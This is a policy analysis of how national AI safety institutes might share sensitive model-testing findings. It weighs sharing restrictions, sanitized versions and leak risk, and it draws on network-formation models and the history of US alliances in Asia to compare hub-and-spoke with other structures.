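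The Forum also warns against rules that discourage openness. If a developer's informal remark about a near miss automatically starts a formal reporting process, the developer will make fewer such remarks. The same could happen between governments. Canada's institute might hesitate to tell CAISI about an odd test result if CAISI then had to treat it as an official incident. A duty to report also doesn't provide staff who can act on the reports. Requiring an explanation before investigators know the cause will produce unreliable reports, so it makes sense to ask for a brief notice first and an explanation later.

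The Forum's members would have to comply with any mandatory reporting rules, so they naturally prefer narrow definitions of an incident. They rightly argue that too many trivial reports can hide the serious ones, but this does not determine where the threshold should be. The Forum says its own sharing agreement, which members signed in March 2025, has led to concrete safety improvements, though its brief describes none of them in detail.

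That agreement limits what recipients may do with the information as well as what members share, and this feature is worth copying. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, such as improving safeguards, detecting threats and designing evaluations, all for safety and security purposes. Governments need such limits even more than companies do, because a state that receives a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could give it to its defenders or to its own hackers. The supplying government would struggle to detect a breach, so the limits work best between governments that already trust each other.

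### Rules that follow the information

Suppliers usually also want a say in where their information goes next. Under originator control, an office may need the supplier's consent before it shows the information even to another office in its own government. US agencies mark such documents ORCON. Intelligence services apply a related principle between countries, the third-party rule, under which a service may not pass a foreign partner's information to a third country or organisation without that partner's consent. The Egmont Group, which connects national financial intelligence units, has a similar consent rule.

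Suppose AISI sends a finding to its Canadian counterpart, which thinks Japan should have it too. The Canadians ask AISI, which can agree, refuse or offer a shorter version. If the finding includes material from OpenAI and CAISI, AISI may first have to ask both. Each additional source could refuse, and asking it takes time. If three sources decide independently and each agrees nine times out of ten, the request succeeds about 73% of the time.

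Sharing restrictions are also difficult to apply when two institutes find the same flaw independently. If Canadian testers receive a British finding under originator control and find the same flaw themselves a month later, they ought to be free to tell Japan about their own result, but Britain's AISI might suspect that its report had told them where to look. A cautious institute might even decline to read a partner's report so that it stays free to discuss its own work. Dated records of each institute's tests would help settle such disputes.

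Originator control can also weaken oversight. Some intelligence services treat parliamentary committees or courts as third parties, so the bodies that should check how a government used the information may need a foreign agency's permission to see it. But abolishing the rule would probably reduce sharing, because suppliers who feared losing control of a secret could keep it to themselves.

A supplier that will not let recipients pass on a full copy can prepare a sanitized version, which leaves out anything that would expose its sources, its methods or a company's secrets. Intelligence agencies often put this version at the end of a report, below a "tear line", so that a recipient can detach it and pass it on.

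### One finding in four versions

Suppose an AI safety body tests a model two months before its planned release. In 7 of 10 attempts, and without human help, the model completes a simulated attack on a type of industrial control system that many countries use. The body could write up this finding for four audiences.

| Version | Readers | What it contains | What it leaves out | Onward sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
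| Full record | The developer and the body's own security agencies | All attempts, settings and logs, and the weaknesses the model exploited | Nothing | Only if the body and the developer agree |
| Version for testers | Trusted partners that can run their own tests | Success rate, test conditions, type of target, defences that stopped the model | Attack steps and trade secrets | One named cyber defence agency in each partner country |
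| Warning | All members of the Network | Type of system at risk, likely date, degree of confidence, what to fix first | The developer's name and details of the test | Operators of the systems at risk |
| Public version | Anyone | General level of ability, outline of the test, advice for defenders | Weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet | Free |

The developer needs the full record to reproduce and fix the problem. A partner's testers need enough detail to build a comparable test in their own laboratory, which they can do without instructions for the original attack. A ministry in a country with few testers needs to know which systems to protect and how much time it has, and has little use for the full record or the testers' version. So the warning has to go out well before release, but the public version can wait until the release or until operators have had time to make repairs.

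Under Thurnherr's procedure, the full record gets a yes to both questions. The version for testers still contains proprietary results about an unreleased model, so it should go only to trusted allies. The warning is a borderline case, and the public version should pass both tests. Different write-ups of one finding can fall into all three of Thurnherr's groups, so it makes more sense to ask the two questions about each document than about a category such as "pre-release results".

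However, *Secrets in Global Governance*, a 2020 book by the political scientists Carnegie and Carson, argues that removing the sensitive parts of a disclosure can destroy its value. A draft chapter of the book describes two flaws in this practice, which intelligence officers call "scrubbing". The reader may need the missing details in order to act. Without them, a reader who knows that the supplier has a stake in the outcome may also not be convinced.

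In 2019, the US accused Russia of secret nuclear tests without giving any details, and Russia called the charge groundless. The US also released a video that it said showed an Iranian crew removing a mine from a damaged tanker, but even some allies were unconvinced, according to Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations*. Some sceptics likewise thought that Anthropic had exaggerated the abilities of its Mythos model, partly because GPT-5.5 did equally well on a range of cyber benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts. If people could doubt claims about such a widely discussed model, they would have more reason to doubt a one-page warning about an unnamed one.

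One remedy is for a second member to read the version for testers, repeat the test and sign the warning too. Japan could then rely on two governments, at least one of which did not make the original finding. The drawback is that one more office would hold the dangerous details. The warning should also state that fuller versions exist, so that no reader mistakes a summary for everything its signers know.

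### The arithmetic of leaks

A rough calculation shows how much sharing a secret more widely might raise the risk of a leak. Suppose that each of the Network's ten bodies has a 2% chance of a breach in any year, that breaches are independent, and that a breach exposes everything the body holds. The 2% figure is illustrative, since nobody outside these bodies knows the real rates. If k bodies hold a secret, the chance that it leaks within a year is 1 − 0.98^k. Over six months, the exponent is k/2.

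| Bodies that hold the secret | Chance of exposure in a year | Chance of exposure in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 9.6% |

A second signatory to the warning would therefore raise the yearly leak risk for the detailed version from 2% to 4%, not counting the risks added by the developer and the security agencies. The risk also depends on how long a secret must be kept. Some findings lose much of their sensitivity within six months because open-weight models catch up so quickly on cyber tasks. A secret that all ten members must keep for six months is about as safe as one that five members must keep for a year.

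The same formula helps compare network structures. If only the hub holds everything and each spoke holds just its own findings, the chance that everything leaks in a year is 2%. If all ten members share everything directly with each other, through 45 links, the chance is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18.3%. A hub that passes on everything it receives creates the same risk with only nine links, because all ten members again hold complete copies. Onward sharing therefore affects this risk more than the shape of the links does.

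Another measure is the number of findings the network should expect to lose each year. Suppose each of the ten bodies contributes one finding. With no sharing, the expected loss is 0.2 findings. If the spokes send theirs to a hub that passes nothing on, the expected loss rises to about 0.38, because two bodies hold each spoke's finding. If every body holds every finding, it is about 1.8. A hub that passes nothing on therefore keeps losses low, but its partners learn nothing from one another, which defeats the purpose of the network.

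Attackers may concentrate on a silent hub, since a single breach there exposes all ten findings. Even if that raised the yearly risk of such a breach to 10%, sharing everything with all members would be riskier, at 25% if the hub remained an equally tempting target. If a multilateral structure made the old hub no more attractive to attackers than any other member, the total risk of sharing everything would fall back to 18.3%. A silent hub would then be more dangerous only if its own yearly risk exceeded 18.3%.

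### The number of readers

Counting only the organizations with access can mislead, because individuals can also leak. Suppose each person with access has a one in a thousand chance of leaking in a given year. An office with 20 such people has a yearly risk of about 2%, as in the calculation above. A hub that gives access to 200 of its own staff has a risk of about 18%, about the same as ten offices with 20 readers each. A government can therefore lose the security advantage of a hub by giving too many of its own staff access, even if it sends no documents abroad.

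The Discord leak is an example of a breach inside a hub. In April 2023 US authorities arrested Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, for posting classified documents on Discord, a chat platform. Teixeira worked on military computer networks and had access to a great deal of intelligence that his job did not require. Many of the documents concerned the war in Ukraine. Others appeared to describe private discussions among South Korean officials, so the leak embarrassed an ally. In November 2024 a court sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison.

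No foreign partner had mishandled a copy, so stricter limits on onward sharing between governments would not have prevented the leak, though giving fewer people inside the US government access might have. One case cannot show whether hubs leak more often than spokes, particularly since the US holds far more secrets than its allies. But it is a good reason for spokes to ask how many people in the hub's government could read what they send.

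### What the study of covert networks adds

The calculation so far does not measure how well members communicate. *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks* (Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers, 2009) examines which structure gives a secret organisation, such as a terrorist group, the best balance between staying hidden and coordinating its members. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) sets out their formulas.

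The communication score is I = n(n − 1) / Σℓ, where n is the number of members and Σℓ is the sum of the shortest distances from every member to every other. If all ten members have direct links, every distance is 1 and the score is 90/90, or 1. In a ten-member hub-and-spoke network, any two spokes are two steps apart, and the score falls to 90/162, or 0.56.

To measure secrecy, Lindelauf and colleagues assumed that an enemy discovers one member at random, then discovers each member linked to that one with probability p. The secrecy score, S, is the average share of the network that stays hidden. For ten members, it is 0.9 − 0.18p for the hub-and-spoke network and 0.9 − 0.9p for the fully linked one. The overall score is S multiplied by I.

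| Chance that a link gives away a neighbour (p) | Hub-and-spoke | All members linked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

The two structures tie at p = 0.5 for any network of more than two members. A hub is better when links are likely to expose people, and direct links among everyone are better when links are fairly safe. Lindelauf and colleagues proved that one or the other of these structures is optimal under these assumptions.

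The result changes if well-connected members are easier to discover, which is more realistic for a hub that everyone knows about. The best structures then include a wheel, which is a hub whose spokes are also linked to their neighbours around the rim. For ten members, the wheel scores 0.293 and the hub-and-spoke network 0.286. The fully linked network scores zero, because in this version of the model one discovery exposes every neighbour, and so the whole network. The wheel's advantage is too small to design a treaty around, but the model gives some support for a mixed network that adds a few direct links between spokes.

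In an extension of the model, some links are riskier than others. If contact between two members is especially dangerous, those two should have as few links as possible to everyone else. This suggests that AI safety bodies should share attack details in a small, separate group and all other information in wider groups.

Unlike terrorist cells, AI safety bodies are publicly known, and what they need to hide is the content of their messages. The closest equivalent of p is the chance that a breach at one body also exposes a partner's secrets. Sending partners only the version they need would lower p, which would make more links worthwhile under the model. The formulas also give secrecy and communication equal weight, which may be wrong for an urgent warning. Real groups don't always follow the theory either. According to *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization*,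 the cells behind attacks in South East Asia and Madrid formed more links as they prepared to act and did little to improve their secrecy. Governments in a crisis might likewise share more widely than their rules allow, so it would be wise to prepare each partner's version in advance.

### Organisations that can keep a secret

All the calculations above treat each extra holder of a secret as a drawback. But a trustworthy holder can also persuade others to share secrets they would otherwise keep. This is Carnegie and Carson's central claim. They describe a "disclosure dilemma", in which a government has evidence that would serve a common goal, but releasing it widely would let others adapt in harmful ways. In the 1990s, for example, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in Bosnia, and Serb forces went back and destroyed the evidence.

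The US was reluctant to give intelligence to the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia until the tribunal adopted procedures to protect confidential material. The US then supplied evidence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević and other leaders. Carnegie and Carson compare an organisation with such procedures to a bank vault. The organisation's staff receive the full evidence, check it and publish only their conclusions. To do this well, the organisation needs secure storage and a reputation for impartial technical judgement. Almost half of the international organisations in Carnegie and Carson's data have some process for handling confidential information. The data cover 106 organisations, according to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of their book.

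Carnegie and Carson's strongest evidence in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) concerns the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began accepting intelligence from some members about others in the early 1990s, after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Using new data on intelligence disclosures to the agency and examining all known cases of nuclear proliferation, they found that stronger protection for intelligence led to more sharing and to fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The result on sharing is more convincing, because the effect on suspected facilities is difficult to separate from the effects of the Cold War ending at about the same time and of inspectors gaining new powers later in the decade.

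Officials told Carnegie and Carson that leaks from the organisations in their study were rare, though officials have an interest in describing their own organisations as secure. Governments usually gave sensitive material to a short list of vetted staff, and small organisations with narrow tasks protected it better than large ones. One official said that members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of the organisation's systems, but used them anyway because almost everyone else was shut out. Members can also leak information. In 2012 a news agency published a document about Iran's nuclear programme that officials from a country critical of Iran had given it to strengthen their case. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), a think tank, took the episode as a reason for the IAEA to handle members' information with care.

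A vault for AI findings could solve the credibility problem in the example above, because a small technical staff could read the full record, repeat the test and tell all ten members whether the warning was sound. The Network's published agreements create no such staff. Governments give the IAEA evidence against rivals, but a dangerous finding about a frontier model is often about a company at home, so a government may see little to gain from reporting it, even to a secure vault.

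A vault also would not stop members from choosing what to put in it. According to *Briefly Noted*, the US gives the IAEA more intelligence than anyone else, so the agency has focused more on countries such as Iran than on American allies such as Pakistan. An AI vault could be skewed in the same way, with many documents on Chinese models and few on American ones, even if every document were accurate.

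## Comparing the structures in a simple model

The leak calculations include what governments lose by sharing information but not what they gain. A simple model from economics compares those gains with the cost of maintaining links. It was not designed for governments, but it gives a rough idea of when a network can rely on one hub and when direct links are worth maintaining.

### How the connections model works

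In *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*, Jackson and Wolinsky (1996) proposed the connections model. In its basic version, each member has information worth 1 to every other member, which loses value as it travels. A member with a direct link to the source receives δ, a number between 0 and 1. A member two steps away receives δ², a member three steps away δ³, and so on. Between AI safety bodies, information could lose value through delay, or because an intermediary passes on a summary instead of the full report.

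Links also cost something. Each side of a link pays c for its upkeep. A member's net gain is therefore

u = (sum of δ^d over all other members) − c × (number of its own links),

where d is the number of steps on the shortest route to each other member. The value of a network is the sum of its members' net gains, and the efficient network is the one with the highest value.

Take two members who already reach each other through a third. Each receives δ² from the other. With a direct link each would receive δ and pay c, so the link is worth opening only if c is less than δ − δ². For n members, Jackson and Wolinsky proved that the efficient network depends on c as follows:

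- If c is below δ − δ², every pair should have a direct link.
- If c is between δ − δ² and δ + (n − 2)δ²/2, the members should form a star, which is the economists' name for a pure hub-and-spoke network.
- If c is higher still, there should be no links at all.

The star has the highest total value in the middle range of link costs because it connects everyone with the fewest possible links, n − 1, and keeps every pair within two steps. Any other network that connects everyone with n − 1 links leaves at least one pair more than two steps apart. Adding a link to the star only shortens one two-step route, and in this range the link costs more than the shorter route is worth. The upper limit of the range is the link cost at which the star's total value falls to zero. This limit rises with n because each new spoke also adds value for all the other spokes.

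### Why a hub may refuse

A star can be the best structure for the group and still leave the hub worse off. The hub has only direct links, so its net gain is (n − 1)(δ − c), and it loses on every link if c exceeds δ. A spoke has one link and a net gain of δ + (n − 2)δ² − c.

Suppose there are ten members, δ is 0.8 and c is 0.9. The star is worth 44.28 in total. Each spoke gains 5.02, but the hub loses 0.9 and would be better off with no links. Jackson and Wolinsky call a network stable if no member wants to drop a link and no two members want to add one. They showed that when c exceeds δ, every member with a link in a stable network has at least two, so the star is unstable because each spoke has only one.

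*A Survey of Models of Network Formation* (Jackson, 2003) suggests that the centre of a star could negotiate payments or favours in return for keeping its links. In the example, a little over 0.1 from each spoke would be enough to keep the hub in the network. Governments could offer test results, seconded staff or diplomatic support. The spokes could also bear the whole cost of the links, as they do in the model in *Core and periphery in networks*, where the centre earns more than anyone else.

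A hub that knows its value may ask for much more than its costs. Jackson and Wolinsky work through a three-member case in which the two sides of each link split the gain from it equally. Each spoke then pays the centre δ²/3. With δ at 0.8 and c at 0.3, a spoke nets about 0.93. If the two spokes open a direct link, the payments stop and each gets 1.00, so they open it even though the total value falls from 3.28 to 3.00. Spokes may want direct links mainly to weaken the hub's bargaining position, even when the links are a poor way to move information.

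A star can survive bargaining, however. Goyal and Vega-Redondo (2007), in *Structural holes in social networks*, studied members who take an equal share of any exchange that passes through them. With no limit on the number of links, a star formed and the hub earned far more than the others. When the number of links per member was limited, the members formed a ring and all earned the same.

A star may never form even if every member would accept it. Jackson describes a result by the economist Alison Watts for cases where a link costs between δ − δ² and δ. If pairs meet at random and add or drop links according to their immediate interests, the chance that they form a star falls towards zero as the group grows. Governments that sign agreements one pair at a time are therefore unlikely to reach the efficient network without planning it.

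### Ten bodies with and without their hub

The Network has ten members, so n is 10. Suppose δ is 0.8, so that information loses a fifth of its value at each step, and c is 0.3. These values of δ and c are illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity for governments. The lower limit, δ − δ², is then 0.16 and the upper limit is 3.36. The star is efficient because c lies between them.

A direct link gives each side 0.8 and takes 0.3 from each, so it adds 1.00 in total. Two spokes that communicate through the hub receive 0.64 each, or 1.28 together, with nothing more deducted. The star has 9 direct links and 36 pairs of spokes, so it is worth 9 × 1.00 + 36 × 1.28 = 55.08. With all 45 direct links, the network is worth 45 × 1.00 = 45.

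Now suppose that the hub leaves and nobody builds new links. The star is worth 0. The fully linked network keeps 36 links and is worth 36, provided the other members stop paying for their links to the hub. If q is the chance that the hub fails, the expected values are:

- star: 55.08(1 − q)
- all links: 45(1 − q) + 36q

The two structures perform equally well when 10.08(1 − q) = 36q, which gives q = 10.08/46.08, or about 22%. Above that chance of failure, the structure with all links is better.

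By relying on the hub, a single pair of spokes gains 0.28 while the hub works and loses 1.00 if it fails, which gives the same threshold of 0.28/1.28, or about 22%. The threshold, 1 − (δ − c)/δ², therefore does not depend on the number of members. It falls to 6% if the cost of a link, c, is 0.2 and rises to 38% if c is 0.4, so 22% is not a reliable figure for governments to plan around.

The star can also lose its advantage if the hub stays but withholds information. If the hub passes on only a share s of what the spokes tell it, the star is worth 9 + 46.08s, which is more than the 45 from all links only if s is above 78%. If the hub held back a quarter of the spokes' information, for example, all links would be the better choice.

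The hub's net gain is 4.5 whether the network is a star or links every pair of governments, while each spoke gets 5.62 in the star and 4.5 with all links. In this model, then, only the spokes do better in the star. Real hubs also gain influence, which the model does not include.

### When the spokes know less than the hub

The comparison so far gives every member's information the same value. This overstates the value of the spokes' information, because the US has most of the leading developers and many AI safety bodies are small. Suppose the hub's information is still worth 1 to each recipient but a spoke's is worth 0.5.

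The hub's information reaches nine spokes at 0.8 each, which adds 7.2. The spokes' information adds 3.6 for the hub and 23.04 for the other spokes. After subtracting 5.4 in costs, the star is worth 28.44. The fully linked network is worth only 12.6, because most of its links connect members that have less information to share. If the hub leaves, it is worth 7.2. The fully linked network is therefore better than the star only if the chance of the hub leaving is more than about 69%.

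A direct link between two spokes costs 0.6 in total. If a spoke's information is worth v, the link yields a benefit of 1.6v, which is less than its cost when v is below 0.375. In that case, a full set of direct links is not worth building even if the hub is certain to fail. Spokes therefore need their own testing capacity before dense links are worthwhile, since ten offices that mostly forward American results to one another would be maintaining 45 links that carry very little new information.

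Spokes also differ in how valuable their information is. *Efficiency and stability in the connections model with heterogeneous nodes* (Olaizola and Valenciano, 2021) proved that in an efficient network the members with the most valuable information have at least as many links as the others. In one example, four members have information worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, δ is 0.5 and each link costs 1 in total. A star centred on the first member and a fully linked network are each worth 9. Adding a link between the second and third members to the star raises its worth to 9.25.

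This supports a few direct links between the most capable spokes, but the threshold is fairly high as long as the hub works. With δ at 0.8 and a total cost of 0.6 per link, two spokes should link directly only if their combined information is worth more than 3.75. In the basic version, a pair's combined information is worth 2. For most spokes, the risk of hub failure is a stronger reason to have a second route.

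### Adding a second hub

Members can have that second route without linking to everyone. Suppose one of the nine spokes becomes a second hub, linked to the first hub and the eight remaining spokes. The network then has 17 links, and its 28 pairs of spokes still communicate in two steps, so it is worth 17 × 1.00 + 28 × 1.28 = 52.84. If either hub leaves, a star of nine members remains, worth 8 × 1.00 + 28 × 1.28 = 43.84.

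The table compares this network with the others and with the wheel from the study of covert networks. The last two columns give expected values for two probabilities of hub failure.

| Structure | Links | Hub works | Hub leaves | 10% chance of failure | 30% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hub | 9 | 55.08 | 0 | 49.57 | 38.56 |
| Two hubs | 17 | 52.84 | 43.84 | 51.94 | 50.14 |
| Wheel | 18 | 52.56 | 37.11 | 51.01 | 47.92 |
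| All links | 45 | 45.00 | 36.00 | 44.10 | 42.30 |

Adding the second hub leaves the group 2.24 worse off if the first hub works and 43.84 better off if the first hub fails, so it is worth having once the chance of failure exceeds 2.24/46.08, or about 5%. The two-hub network is also worth 7.84 more than the network with all links, whether or not the first hub works. The wheel is worth more than the network with all links too, but it uses one more link than the two-hub network and is worth less in both cases.

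Weak spokes reduce the value of a second hub much less than they reduce the value of a full set of direct links. In the next table, the second hub's information is worth no more than any other spoke's.

| Value of a spoke's information | All links beat one hub above | Two hubs beat one hub above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 38% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 15% |
| 0.375 | never | 22% |

Each spoke needs only one extra link, to a second hub, to keep reaching everyone if the first hub leaves. The link is useful even if the second hub has few findings of its own, as long as it passes on what others send.

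Links can also fail while all the members remain, for example if a secure line breaks or a contact changes jobs. *A strategic analysis of network reliability* (Bala and Goyal, 2000) found that with unreliable links, a large group and moderate costs, the efficient network stays connected after the loss of any one link. A network with two hubs meets this standard, but a star does not. Ten members may be too few for the result to apply, but it also favors two hubs over one.

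### What could reverse the result

The calculations assume that the hub is the member that fails. If the failing member were chosen at random, the star would do much better. In nine cases out of ten it would lose only a spoke and still be worth 43.84, so its average worth after a failure would be 39.46, compared with 36 for the fully linked network. The star would therefore be better even if some member were certain to fail.

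Larger networks show the same contrast. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) simulated networks in which a few members have very many links. Communication barely suffered when random members failed, but the network broke into fragments when the most connected members were removed first. In networks where everyone had a similar number of links, it made little difference which members were removed. Albert and colleagues found the same weakness in maps of the internet and part of the web. An attacker who can choose a target will choose the hub, so a star's good record under ordinary failures is weak evidence that it would survive an attack.

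Protecting the hub could restore the star's advantage. In *Network Design and Defence*, Dziubiński and Goyal (2012) studied a designer who can pay for links and for protection, and an adversary who then removes up to k members. In their basic version, the designer needs all the surviving members to stay connected. Without protection, a network of ten members needs 15 links to withstand the loss of any two. A star with a protected centre needs only 9, so it is cheaper if protecting the centre costs less than 6 links.

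However, protection can fail. In an example with six members and two attacks, Dziubiński and Goyal found that the best design could be two protected hubs, each linked to all four other members. This resembles the two-hub network above, and an attacker likewise has to defeat both hubs to break it. In later work, Dziubiński and Goyal (2017) found that letting each member choose its own protection can leave the group much worse off. A hub that counts only its own losses might spend too little on security, which gives spokes a reason to help pay for it. But security measures can't stop a government from withholding information or leaving.

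Leaks are harder to add to the model. Dense links are especially dangerous when a break-in can spread along them. *Attack, Defense and Contagion in Networks* (Goyal and Vigier, 2014) models an attacker who uses each captured member to reach others. In a wide range of cases, the best design is a star with all its protection at the centre, although several hubs or separate groups do better under some conditions. According to Dziubiński and Goyal, an earlier version of that work found that a designer with no protection to deploy should split the network into separate parts. A serious risk of spreading break-ins could therefore overturn the case for linking every pair of members, even when the hub is likely to fail.

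*How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) describes a similar trade-off in criminal organisations, where sharing information widely can build trust but exposes the group to the police. The paper's analysis can justify either a hierarchy or separate cells, which adds to the case for keeping attack details within a small group.

The star compares better with all links if its members can rebuild it after losing the hub. Suppose the hub leaves at the start of a year and the nine remaining members later form a new star, which would be worth 43.84 over a full year. If they can do this within about nine weeks, one hub is better than all links at any chance of failure. If they need six months, all links are better only when the chance of failure is above 42%. This calculation weights every week equally, which is doubtful for warnings, because a dangerous model could appear during the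 weeks without a hub.

The most serious problem with adding a second hub is that both hubs could fail together. If both leave, the remaining eight members have no links, whereas a fully linked network that lost the same two members would still be worth 28. Linking every member is therefore better than using two hubs if the chance that both hubs fail exceeds 22%. Two independent failures would be very unlikely, but the failures may be connected. The UK is the obvious candidate for a second hub because it has many bilateral links, but if Washington stopped sharing, it could also cut off the UK's supply of American models, as it briefly did in September. A second hub protects the network best if it can also test models that it obtains without American help, such as open-weight models.

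## Judging the hub's control and the partners' trust

The connections model leaves out the influence that a hub gains over its partners. American alliances are a useful case for studying that influence. In Europe the US joined NATO, whose members all promise to help defend one another. In East Asia it signed separate treaties with Japan in 1951, South Korea in 1953 and Taiwan in 1954, and these allies did not promise to defend one another. If the US chose separate treaties to control its allies, an AI hub may also resist direct links between its partners. If the allies preferred separate treaties, an AI hub's partners could lack direct links even when the hub would welcome them.

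### Who wanted hub-and-spoke in Asia?

Cha (2009) argues in *Powerplay* that Washington chose separate treaties to restrain risky allies. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, wanted to reunify Korea by force, and Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, wanted to retake mainland China. Either could have drawn the US into a much larger war. But American officials did not feel free to abandon these allies, because they believed in the domino theory, the idea that one country's fall to communism would bring down its neighbours. They decided to make each ally dependent on American aid and to adjust the aid when that ally seemed likely to start a fight. In a multilateral alliance, the US would have had to share such decisions with other members.

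Cha described some of the archival evidence in a talk, Carnegie Council's *Powerplay* (2016). President Eisenhower would not approve a shipment of planes to Chiang until Chiang promised to stop funding guerrillas in Burma. The leaders of South Korea, Taiwan and the Philippines all proposed some kind of Asian NATO, but Washington was unenthusiastic. American planners wanted control in Japan too, even though nobody expected it to start a war, because they saw it as the only great power in Asia.

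*Why is There No NATO in Asia* (Hemmer and Katzenstein, 2002) puts more weight on identity. A multilateral alliance gives weaker members a say in what the strongest one does, so it requires more trust than a set of separate treaties. American officials trusted Europeans with this influence because they saw Europeans as part of the same civilisation and expected them to be great powers again. Many of the same officials looked down on Asians. A State Department memo on a possible Pacific pact warned that joint Western action would imply that Americans thought Asians inferior, "because that is indeed our attitude". As secretary of state, Dean Acheson made at least eleven trips to Europe and none to East Asia.

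Hemmer and Katzenstein use the comparison between the two regions to challenge simpler explanations. The US was far stronger than its partners in both regions, so a general reluctance to share control cannot explain why it shared control only in Europe. Fear of Japan does not fully explain the difference either, because Germany was at least as unpopular with its neighbours, and the US pushed them much harder to accept Germany than it pushed Japan's neighbours to accept Japan.

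Identity explains other cases less well, however. In 1947 the US signed a multilateral defence treaty with Latin American countries, although its officials hardly regarded Latin Americans as equals. Hemmer and Katzenstein also admit that the evidence on what lay behind these attitudes is sketchy, and they did not fully study how the Asian governments' own policies affected Washington. Hatch (2022), in *European integration Asian subordination*, combines identity with power to explain the American choice.

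*Network Connections and the Emergence of the Hub-and-Spokes Alliance System* (Izumikawa, 2020) disputes the assumption that Washington wanted a hub-and-spokes system. American policy papers from 1952 onwards favoured a regional pact that included Japan. Eisenhower wanted to limit military spending, and allies who defended one another would have needed less American help. In July 1954 he asked Rhee to restore normal relations with Japan, an essential step towards a pact. Rhee refused, which angered Eisenhower. By 1959 American officials had lowered their expectations, but neither Eisenhower nor his successor, Kennedy, gave up on the pact.

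Izumikawa also used Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese records, which show how hard the allies worked for direct ties to Washington. In May 1950 Japanese Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida secretly offered to let American bases stay after the occupation. His advisers feared a sudden American withdrawal and wanted a treaty to prevent it. When Dulles's delegation came to Tokyo in early 1951, the Japanese presented a draft bilateral treaty and rejected a regional pact. Four years later Japan offered to help defend areas such as Guam, but not South Korea or Taiwan.

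In South Korea's case, the United States did not want the treaty at first. Eisenhower turned down Rhee's request in May 1953, during the Korean War armistice talks. In June Rhee released 27,000 North Korean prisoners of war, which could have wrecked the talks. American officials considered a coup against him, then offered the treaty. No document proves that Rhee freed the prisoners to get the treaty, but he had repeatedly made one a condition for accepting the armistice.

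Izumikawa ranks each government's preferences. A defensive pact would have protected its members from attack, while an offensive one would have helped them take territory from communist governments.

| Government | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Defensive pact | Hub-and-spoke | Offensive pact |
| Japan | Hub-and-spoke | Defensive pact | Offensive pact |
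| South Korea | Offensive pact | Hub-and-spoke | Defensive pact |
| Taiwan | Offensive pact | Defensive pact | Hub-and-spoke |

If hub-and-spoke continues unless all four governments agree to replace it, Japan and South Korea would block a defensive pact, and Japan and the US would block an offensive one. Hub-and-spoke would survive even though only Japan, which is not the hub, prefers it to both alternatives.

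*Current U.S. Policy Toward The Far East* (Lay, 1954), a policy paper from December 1954, supports both Cha and Izumikawa. Lay circulated it to the National Security Council after Eisenhower had approved it. One paragraph sets the goal of a Western Pacific defence arrangement with Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Philippines "as soon as possible". Others require safeguards against attacks by South Korea or Taiwan. The Council had already included the regional goal in an earlier version.

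Cha's account explains the terms of the treaties well. South Korea had to leave its forces under American operational control, and Taiwan had to promise not to launch large attacks on the mainland without consulting Washington. But Izumikawa better explains why the allies had no treaties with one another, because the evidence comes from their own records as well as American ones. The American policy papers show what officials hoped for, but not how much they were willing to do to get it. If Hemmer and Katzenstein are right that Washington pushed harder in Europe, it may have wanted an Asian pact only as long as the pact required little of the United States.

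Both sides agree that American dominance delayed the growth of links among the spokes. Cha (2016) makes this point in *Powerplay*, and in the Carnegie Council talk he said the delay occurred because these countries already got what they wanted from the US.

### Negative connections

Izumikawa explains the missing links between spokes with a theory of exchange from sociology. In a simple case, four governments face a common threat. A, the hub, has by far the most military power, B has less, and C and D have the least. B, C and D each want a tie to A first, because A can protect them much better than they can protect one another. Once a spoke has A's protection, a promise from another spoke adds little, and the spoke must promise help in return and may have to fight in the other's war. A stronger tie to the hub therefore gives a spoke less reason to link with other spokes, which Izumikawa calls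 a negative connection between the two kinds of tie.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the value of protection is the square root of its amount, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. A spoke that receives 81 units from the hub has protection worth 9. A pact with another spoke would add 19 units and raise the value to 10, a gain of 1. If the pact has drawbacks worth 2, the spoke should refuse it. If the hub provides only 6 units, the same pact raises the value from about 2.45 to 5, a gain of about 2.55, and the spoke should sign.

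The theory therefore predicts that spokes will link up when the hub weakens or seems less committed. Spokes also have a reason to link up because having other partners lets them bargain harder with the hub. The theory also allows for a hub that encourages these links because it wants its allies to share the burden, as Eisenhower did.

The three Asian allies fit this pattern. Japan felt the most secure and had the least interest in its neighbours. Taiwan felt the least secure and tried hardest to build a regional pact, even with Japan, its enemy in the last war. South Korea was in between. In late October 1953, weeks after signing its treaty with Washington, South Korea turned down Taiwan's proposed defence treaty. Rhee said it would have no practical effect.

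Changes over time are better evidence, because they hold a country's history and geography constant. Around the start of 1961, members of the incoming Kennedy administration hinted at better relations with China, and Taiwan feared that Washington would abandon it. That January, Taiwan joined the Philippines, South Korea and South Vietnam in a conference of foreign ministers. In August, it gave Washington an outline for a joint land force from five Asian countries, with American commanders and American air and naval support.

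This plan shows a limit to the prediction, because Taiwan wanted to keep the US as its hub and gave it the leading role in the proposed organisation. The plan also failed, since one worried spoke cannot build a network without partners who are worried too. Izumikawa presents the study as a first test of whether the theory is plausible, and three allies in one region cannot establish a general law. The later ties among America's Asian allies and the events of 2026 provide further tests.

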